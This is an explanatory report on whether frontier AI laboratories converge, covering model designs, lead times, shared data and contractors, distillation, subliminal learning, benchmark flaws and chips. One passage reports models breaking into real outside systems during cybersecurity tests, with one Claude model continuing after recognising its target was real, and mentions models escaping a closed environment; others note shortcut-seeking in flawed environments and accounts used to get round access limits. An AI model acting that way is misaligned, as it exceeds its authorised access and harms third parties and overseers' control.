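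The designs differ most in how they handle attention, which needs more memory as a text gets longer. In Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, several attention units share the same stored information about earlier tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of that information, a technique that DeepSeek invented and Moonshot AI adopted for Kimi K2. In every other layer of gpt-oss-120b, attention also covers only the last 128 tokens. Alibaba later replaced most of the attention layers in Qwen3-Next with a mechanism that needs less computation. The number of experts per layer also varies, with 128 in Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi K2.

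None of this evidence shows what is inside the closed models. OpenAI used the standard parts in a model it gave away, but its flagship models may or may not resemble that one.

### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, July 2026).

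The seven-week figure makes the race look closer than it sometimes was. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if the increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores or the new model comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for 98, so OpenAI's first reasoning models held the lead for more than six months. The first reasoning model from another company to take the lead was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's record of the index.

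The leader can also change often without any copying. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025. That is close to the median lead. Two laboratories that never looked at each other's work would trade places about this often if they improved at the same pace and took turns releasing models.

The lag of open-weight models measures catching up more directly. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, which is a lenient figure. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the one it was catching. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress, since the leading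 score has been rising by about 14 points a year.

The true gap may be wider still. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones, and that companies with closed models sometimes withhold their best models. In one comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

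Analysts disagree about whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's estimate rose slightly, from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months for 2026. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models take about half as long in each era as in the one before to match the closed model that began it. An updated version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, passed GPT-5.2 after six. Three eras are little evidence of a trend, and the analysts chose both the landmark models and the tests. Their method also measures only the time taken to match the first model of an era, ignoring better closed models released in the meantime.

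Rivals took four to eight and a half months to catch up with o1, depending on whether one goes by R1's AIME score, the first change of leader or the SemiAnalysis composite. All three measures start from o1's release, but OpenAI had presumably known how to build the model for some time by then. GPT-4, for example, had finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

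There are only informal guesses about how much insiders know that outsiders don't. One AI safety researcher who often talks to laboratory staff thinks a company's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing everything semi-public, including rumours, two and a half months early. Staff he asked gave similar answers. His guess may not hold for a competitor that wants to build the same model, because he was thinking of knowledge relevant to safety, and he considers new algorithms the least important kind of secret for that purpose.

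Equal scores don't show that two laboratories use the same method. R1 came close to o1 on several tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much their training methods have in common. RoseTTAFold, by contrast, shared AlphaFold 2's general design but scored ten points lower. A short lag is evidence that rivals can quickly reach the same level of ability, whether by copying, distillation (training on another model's outputs) or finding their own method.

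### Does secrecy slow the followers?

Laboratories have become more guarded since the transformer paper. OpenAI has withheld the main design details of its flagship models since GPT-4, and Google DeepMind delays publication of some research papers by six months.

Laboratories have changed their policies on open weights in both directions, according to Epoch AI. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu became more open by imitating a competitor. It gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and named DeepSeek as a reason.

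It is unclear whether secrecy lengthens a laboratory's lead. OpenAI disclosed very little about GPT-4, which had the longest lead, but there were also fewer well-funded competitors in 2023. Leads have been much shorter since then, even though the leading companies have remained secretive. Secrecy could explain why open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind, but so could unequal spending. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

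Epoch AI argues that copying can't make up for a gap of that size. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. The richer laboratories can copy too, most easily from competitors that publish their weights.

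This argument is about who will lead, and it is compatible with convergence. A laboratory that is always six months behind may still use the same methods as the leader, and the leader may adopt some of its followers' methods too. A six-month embargo on papers also does little to prevent convergence if seeing a product is enough for rivals to start work on their own versions. DeepSeek released R1 less than five months after o1-preview, when OpenAI had still not published its recipe.

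## What do laboratories take from the same suppliers and from one another's models?

Two laboratories that never read each other's papers could still build similar models if they trained on the same text and paid the same people to correct the models' answers. A laboratory can also train its model on answers from a rival's model, which may pass on habits and mistakes that no paper describes.

### The same text

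Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. In 2020 OpenAI drew 60% of GPT-3's training mix from a filtered version of Common Crawl. Three years later Meta drew 67% of the mix for its first LLaMA model from Common Crawl and another 15% from C4, Google's cleaned-up version of one month of Common Crawl. The leading American laboratories no longer publish these proportions. They also run their own crawlers and filter the results differently, so outsiders cannot tell how much text their current models share.

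Licensed archives overlap too, since a publisher earns more by selling to several buyers. Reddit and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow each signed deals with both Google and OpenAI in 2024. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, which had no such deal, alleging that it had taken the same posts without permission.

### The same contractors

Laboratories pay contractors for material that the web doesn't supply: rankings of a model's answers, and example solutions written by experts in law, medicine or programming. Contractors also sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a web shop, with tasks and a program that checks whether the model has completed them.

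In 2025 the best-known contractors each served several competitors. Surge AI's customers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and Mercor worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Scale AI had supplied Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI before Meta bought 49% of it in June. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the firm. Both had been willing to share a supplier with Meta, but they presumably objected to Meta owning nearly half of it because a contractor can see what each customer is trying to teach its models.

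Laboratories that share a contractor may still receive different data, because each can write its own instructions and demand exclusive use of the answers. Even so, the same doctor may grade two companies' models by much the same standards. Shared environments could create a closer link. If an environment's checking program has a gap that lets a model pass without doing the task, every laboratory that buys the environment risks training its model to use the same shortcut. The contracts are confidential, so it is unclear how often contractors sell the same environment to more than one laboratory.

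### How distillation copies mistakes

Distillation begins with a set of prompts. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them, and the developer may discard poor answers. The developer then trains another model, the student, to make the teacher's answers more likely, one token at a time. As Epoch AI points out, the word originally meant training on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A rival who uses a commercial product usually sees only the text, and for each token of that text the training error is:

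loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

Under this formula, the loss falls as B's system gives A's words a higher probability, whether or not those words are correct. Suppose a medical leaflet says to take a tablet once a day, and laboratory A's system mistranslates "once" as "twice". Laboratory B trains on A's translations. The loss on that word is about 2.3 if B's system gives "twice" a probability of 10%, but only 0.36 if it gives 70%, so training pushes B's system towards A's mistake. B can filter out wrong answers where a program can check them, as in arithmetic or code, but it has no such filter for tone or for what A's system leaves out.

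A teacher model can also score the student's own answers, which trains the student to write answers that the teacher scores highly. Either form of distillation can make two systems fail on the same cases.

### Anthropic's accusation

Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do this with Claude. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

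Anthropic says that MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade answers against a rubric, and to rephrase politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

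Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports by other firms, and that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It published totals but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution, and its statement includes no reply from the accused companies. Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

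The counts don't show how much the three companies' models gained. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. It also uses a guess by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that an exchange with Claude runs to 10,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax would have collected around 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.5 billion. Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on extracted capabilities is therefore more plausible for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, at least for capabilities extracted from Claude.

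Some analysts look for signs of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that each model overuses. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give the method, and says it has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

### How much can a student learn?

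DeepSeek's own experiment is the clearest public example. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked reasoning, with these results:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
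| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size. The smallest still solved more than twice as many AIME problems as GPT-4o had in 2024. It did much worse on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options scores 25%. Small students seem to learn how to work through mathematics more easily than they learn scientific knowledge.

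Across a wider range of tasks, Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a developer reach a given level of performance with several times less compute, though it calls the evidence patchy. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most that saving. Another example is OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. People preferred GPT-5 to it only about 56% of the time, though OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

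Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Leading companies can keep their best models from the public, and a model trained on a rival's answers may do well on particular benchmarks but badly elsewhere. A developer that wants strong reasoning in many settings probably still has to build environments and run its own reinforcement learning. Laboratories could therefore still diverge even after one has trained on another's outputs.

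### Subliminal learning

A student model might also inherit traits that its training data never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything besides numbers and separators, train a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before this training, even though the instruction about cats was not in its training data. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

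The team's explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In that case, an adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's tends to make its other behaviour more like the teacher's too. When the two had different base models, the effect mostly disappeared. This seriously limits what we can conclude from the experiment about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which each pre-train their own base models.

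Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether anything transfers between different base models, but most of those that used numbers found little transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between Qwen and OLMo models, in either direction, and concluded that none did. Skills may also transfer poorly between different base models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on unrelated answers from a skilled teacher with the same base model. A student with a different base, Nemotron,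 scored 9.5%, against 9.8% for the untrained model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) is the most systematic comparison, varying the starting weights, training data and architecture of small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any student in a control group did, and the typical one became 35 percentage points more likely to name it. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. So the preference can transfer without a shared base model, but the effect is much larger with one.

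Tang and colleagues got a different result when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of this transfer probably depended on the probabilities of animal words, because it fell sharply when the researchers removed those words from the calculation. A company that collects a rival's answers through fake accounts would normally have ordinary prose but not these probabilities. Other teams have found that prose can carry a preference from one model family to another even after filtering, perhaps because it leaves more room for hints than numbers do.

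Researchers also dispute how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and report that it vanishes when they train the whole model. Tang and colleagues did produce it with full training, but in a model with only 160 million weights. If subliminal learning matters in practice, it probably matters most among companies that build on the same open-weight model, or when a laboratory trains one version of a model on the outputs of another. Rivals with separate base models face a greater risk from visible mistakes in the teacher model's answers.

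### One testing firm, four laboratories

Laboratories share suppliers for testing as well as for training. Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests whether unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks. By September 2025 OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in reports on several models, including GPT-5, and Anthropic was using Irregular's scoring framework, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

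On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, all involving test environments from the cybersecurity firm Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had entered a real website during Irregular's tests, and CTV News reported that Meta made a similar disclosure that week. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. OpenAI's better-known breach of Hugging Face in July was a separate event, in which the models escaped from a closed environment.

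Irregular mistakenly left internet access open in tests that Anthropic and OpenAI believed were sealed. In one scenario, it also gave a fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to "human oversight" and traces the disclosures to a single scenario. Anthropic describes three different scenarios and attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It also accepts that both companies should have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully.

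The models all had the same open connection but did not all respond alike. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so at first they had reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer internal model stopped once it found evidence that its target was real. Google says Gemini also stopped before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences between its models, since nobody designed the incidents as a comparison.

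Four companies' models broke into real systems, but this is better evidence that laboratories depend on the same tester than that their models share a flaw. The breaches had a common cause outside the models, and they were rare. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular adds that the matching company's site was poorly protected, so most frontier models could easily have entered it.

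Irregular, the shared supplier, also helped to spread the warning. Anthropic notified it on 27 July, and it notified OpenAI two days later. Irregular has since cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with Irregular. They have few alternatives. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), citing CNBC, names only METR and Apollo Research as other organisations able to run advanced tests of this kind.

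## Do common benchmarks steer laboratories toward the same systems?

Laboratories are tested on the same benchmarks, as well as by the same testers. A company with a high score on a well-known benchmark can show it to customers who have no time to try every model, to investors, and to researchers who want to join a leading team. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks also influence research directions and funding. If a higher score is worth money, competing laboratories all have a reason to choose their training data, practice tasks and even new staff for their effect on that score.

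Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, so developers may use them throughout training to check progress often, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). A laboratory tends to finish with several versions of a model that are about equally good overall but have different strengths. Singh and colleagues point out that a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can decide which version the company releases. Two laboratories that both choose this way could release similar models even if their training had produced quite different candidates.

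### The same ability or the same test

Laboratories that train on the answers to the same benchmark can end up with systems that make the same errors. Suppose two laboratories compete on a public test of 500 medical leaflets, each with a reference translation. If both train on those translations, their scores will rise without much improvement on new leaflets, which is called overfitting, and both systems will learn any mistakes in the translations. If both instead collect more medical text and get better at translating any leaflet, they have aimed at the same ability, but they may have used different methods and may still fail on different leaflets.

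The usual protection is to split the data. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that developers may do anything they like with the training set but compete on a separate test set. That separation is hard to maintain when the test is public and the training data come from the public web. Even a laboratory that keeps the test questions out of its training data can practise on thousands of very similar ones.

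Outsiders can't easily tell whether a rising score reflects better general capability or tuning for the benchmark. Researchers who compare models across many tests therefore try to avoid the problem from the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, left out systems that developers had tuned heavily for one benchmark, because including them would distort its estimates of general capability.

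### How many tests do laboratories share?

Laboratories mostly advertise different benchmarks, which suggests that common tests do not steer them all. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. At least one benchmark appeared for 112 of the models, and there were 231 different benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer each, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

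Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators call it a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning.

These figures are the strongest evidence against steering by shared tests, but they count every benchmark equally, no matter how often developers cite it. The 89 single-release benchmarks account for 89 mentions in total, while AIME 2025, a later edition of the mathematics exam on which OpenAI tested o1, accounts for more than 40 because it appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. In addition, 74.5% of announcements cited at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The overlap among language models is probably higher, since the study also covered models that generate images, audio or video, for which a mathematics exam would make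 little sense. Sharing also seems more common among closed models, which include most of the American flagships. Of the benchmarks cited for closed models, 23.7% appeared in just one release, compared with 39.3% for open-weight models.

A few shared tests could therefore do much to steer laboratories toward the same systems, and the popular ones cover few subjects. The paper classifies ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as tests of mathematics and three as tests of coding. (The ten include GPQA Diamond, although the paper lists its subjects as chemistry, physics and biology.) A program can check answers in mathematics and code, which makes both subjects convenient for testing and for reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1, so laboratories might have concentrated on them even without the benchmarks.

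Baack and colleagues mention institutional isomorphism as one possible effect of benchmarks, and one of their findings fits the idea that laboratories copy one another's choice of test. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after that estimate. July is the middle of the year, so this shows only that the criticism did not stop the benchmark from spreading. Laboratories may also have kept citing it because customers wanted to compare new models with old ones.

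The study's more basic limitation is that announcements are advertising. Baack and colleagues themselves think the benchmarks companies highlight are unlikely to match the full set they use internally. A company can leave out a test it does badly on, so laboratories could train for the same tests and advertise different ones. They could also advertise the same tests without having trained for them. Only the laboratories' internal lists of tests could settle this, and laboratories rarely publish them.

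The popular benchmarks also change. In 2025, announcements cited tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often and tests of agent tasks more often. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning were published that year. The shift toward agent tasks may reflect what customers wanted from AI agents rather than the influence of the tests.

### Different tests, similar rankings

Two laboratories could aim at different tests and still move in the same direction if those tests rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. It measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank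 on a mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

Epoch AI warns that release dates inflate some of these correlations. Its data for one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Five shared models is also a very small sample.

A newer study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), avoids the second problem by running the same 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capabilities. It found that tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed about as closely as two tests of the same capability. But the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights, so differences in size could account for much of the agreement. Leading models are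 much closer in ability, so the tests might agree less about them.

If the agreement does hold among leading models, whatever raises a laboratory's score on one benchmark will tend to raise its score on the others, even unusual ones. A varied set of benchmarks may therefore still steer laboratories toward similar systems. That would weaken the argument from the 63.2% figure, because laboratories that cite different tests could be competing on much the same abilities.

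The correlations can't show that benchmarks caused laboratories to move in that direction. More compute and better data would probably raise most scores even if nobody published them. Models with similar rankings may also fail on different questions, and benchmark scores contain a smaller, second component that separates some laboratories from others. Part of the agreement may come from how the tests are built, since Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks about the same concept. They also left out every benchmark that needed a human grader or a conversation of several turns, and models might have ranked differently on those.

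The 39 safety benchmarks in the study agreed much less, and two meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. A laboratory that raised its score on one test of refusals might do no better on another, so shared safety tests probably steer laboratories less consistently than shared capability tests do. Some may steer them towards something other than safety. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a laboratory could appear to reduce bias by making its model better at reasoning.

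### The SWE-bench audits

When many laboratories rely on one benchmark, they also share its mistakes. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and the unrepaired code, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Some of those tests rejected correct repairs, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The new version became standard in announcements of frontier models and was the seventh most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' ranking for 2025.

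On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
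- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages imply about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. If the rest were sound, a model that failed every faulty problem could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch had previously put the error rate at 5 to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

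GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their published solutions from memory. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave exact line numbers. OpenAI published its most striking examples but no rate for each model, so its report does not show which laboratory's model had memorised the most.

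Here the shared training data and the shared test reinforced each other. All three laboratories had apparently trained on the same public code, and a model that remembers the published answer has an advantage when a test requires a name that the task doesn't state. Laboratories that chose their training data to raise this score would all have been pushed towards recall. Nobody has shown that this changed how the models write code in ordinary use.

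OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In the eight months before the second audit, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. If that is right, broken tasks that the best model passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, since the model failed only about 20% of all tasks. It could pass broken tasks because some of the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

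Faulty benchmark tasks are also common outside coding. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including some common in recent announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies. It found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%). When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% and some models changed rank.

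The 25.7% figure is uncertain because the automated auditor also makes mistakes. On one agent benchmark, an earlier version of Claude fully identified 14 of the 21 faults the benchmark's maintainers had found independently. If many benchmark designers relied on Claude for such audits, any fault it tends to miss could remain in the tests every laboratory uses.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new coding benchmarks from scratch, and has argued for keeping tests private. Private tests are harder for models to memorise. If each laboratory wrote its own, the tests would also put less pressure on laboratories to build similar systems, but customers would find it harder to compare models. Some laboratories are already moving towards writing their own tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models.

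### Voting for the better answer

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena, ranks models without an answer key. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a strength, written π, chosen to fit the votes as well as possible under this formula:

P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

A model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in three votes out of four. The published scores are a rescaled version of these strengths.

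Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 providers. Many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that a company could test several unreleased versions under false names and publish a score only for the one it released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested ten over roughly the same period. The largest companies also received the most data from the site. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

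To see how much private testing could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many versions and publishing only the best score, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

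LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects that simulation because its result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also says that any provider may test as many versions as the site can handle, and that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. Willison thought LMArena's first replies avoided the main issue, that companies could withdraw weak versions without anyone seeing their scores.

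The two sides disagree about how much a company gains from lucky scores, but convergence depends more on companies using the benchmark to choose which version to release. LMArena openly defends this use. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical reply, argues that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. If several laboratories choose their releases this way, the same crowd of voters helps select all of their products. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several versions, and says that Arena shares conversations from those tests to help them improve their models. Arena now marks such a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release.

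The crowd has particular interests. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Questions also recur, which helps companies that have kept the old ones. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from such data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-weight model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training mix. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult questions from the site. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

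LMArena objects that a language model judged these answers, so the gains may not carry over to its human voters. Singh and colleagues see the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test and cannot measure whether a model's written answers have become clearer or more helpful, so some of the improvement may have been real.

Voting on Arena could plausibly make models' styles more alike, but this has not been shown. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats popular on the site. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public one, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta evidently believed it could train a model to write in a style voters liked, but because it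 used a separate version, that style may not have reached its ordinary product. Singh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred their models' answers, but did not test whether models from different laboratories had begun to write alike.

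## How do common chips and cloud providers shape what gets built?

Laboratories usually have to buy or rent their chips. Laboratories that use the same chips may favour the designs that run fastest on them. Depending on the same suppliers also exposes laboratories to the same outages and shortages. Suppliers that own part of a laboratory may influence its strategy.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the best-known source for the idea that computer hardware influences the direction of research. In Hooker's terms, an idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

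Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors (CPUs) fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel, which made training large networks impractical. Graphics processing units (GPUs), sold mainly for video games, do many simple calculations at once. Researchers began using them to train networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

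Ideas that lost because of hardware are harder to identify. Hooker suggests capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. But capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, so almost any method's failure could be blamed on the chips.

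Hooker expected specialised chips to make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers favoured calculations that existing models already needed. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, for instance by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common and so creating a market for them. But if most of the money comes from companies that train transformers, chip designers who listen to their customers will probably make transformers even cheaper to run relative to the alternatives.

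### Counting operations per byte

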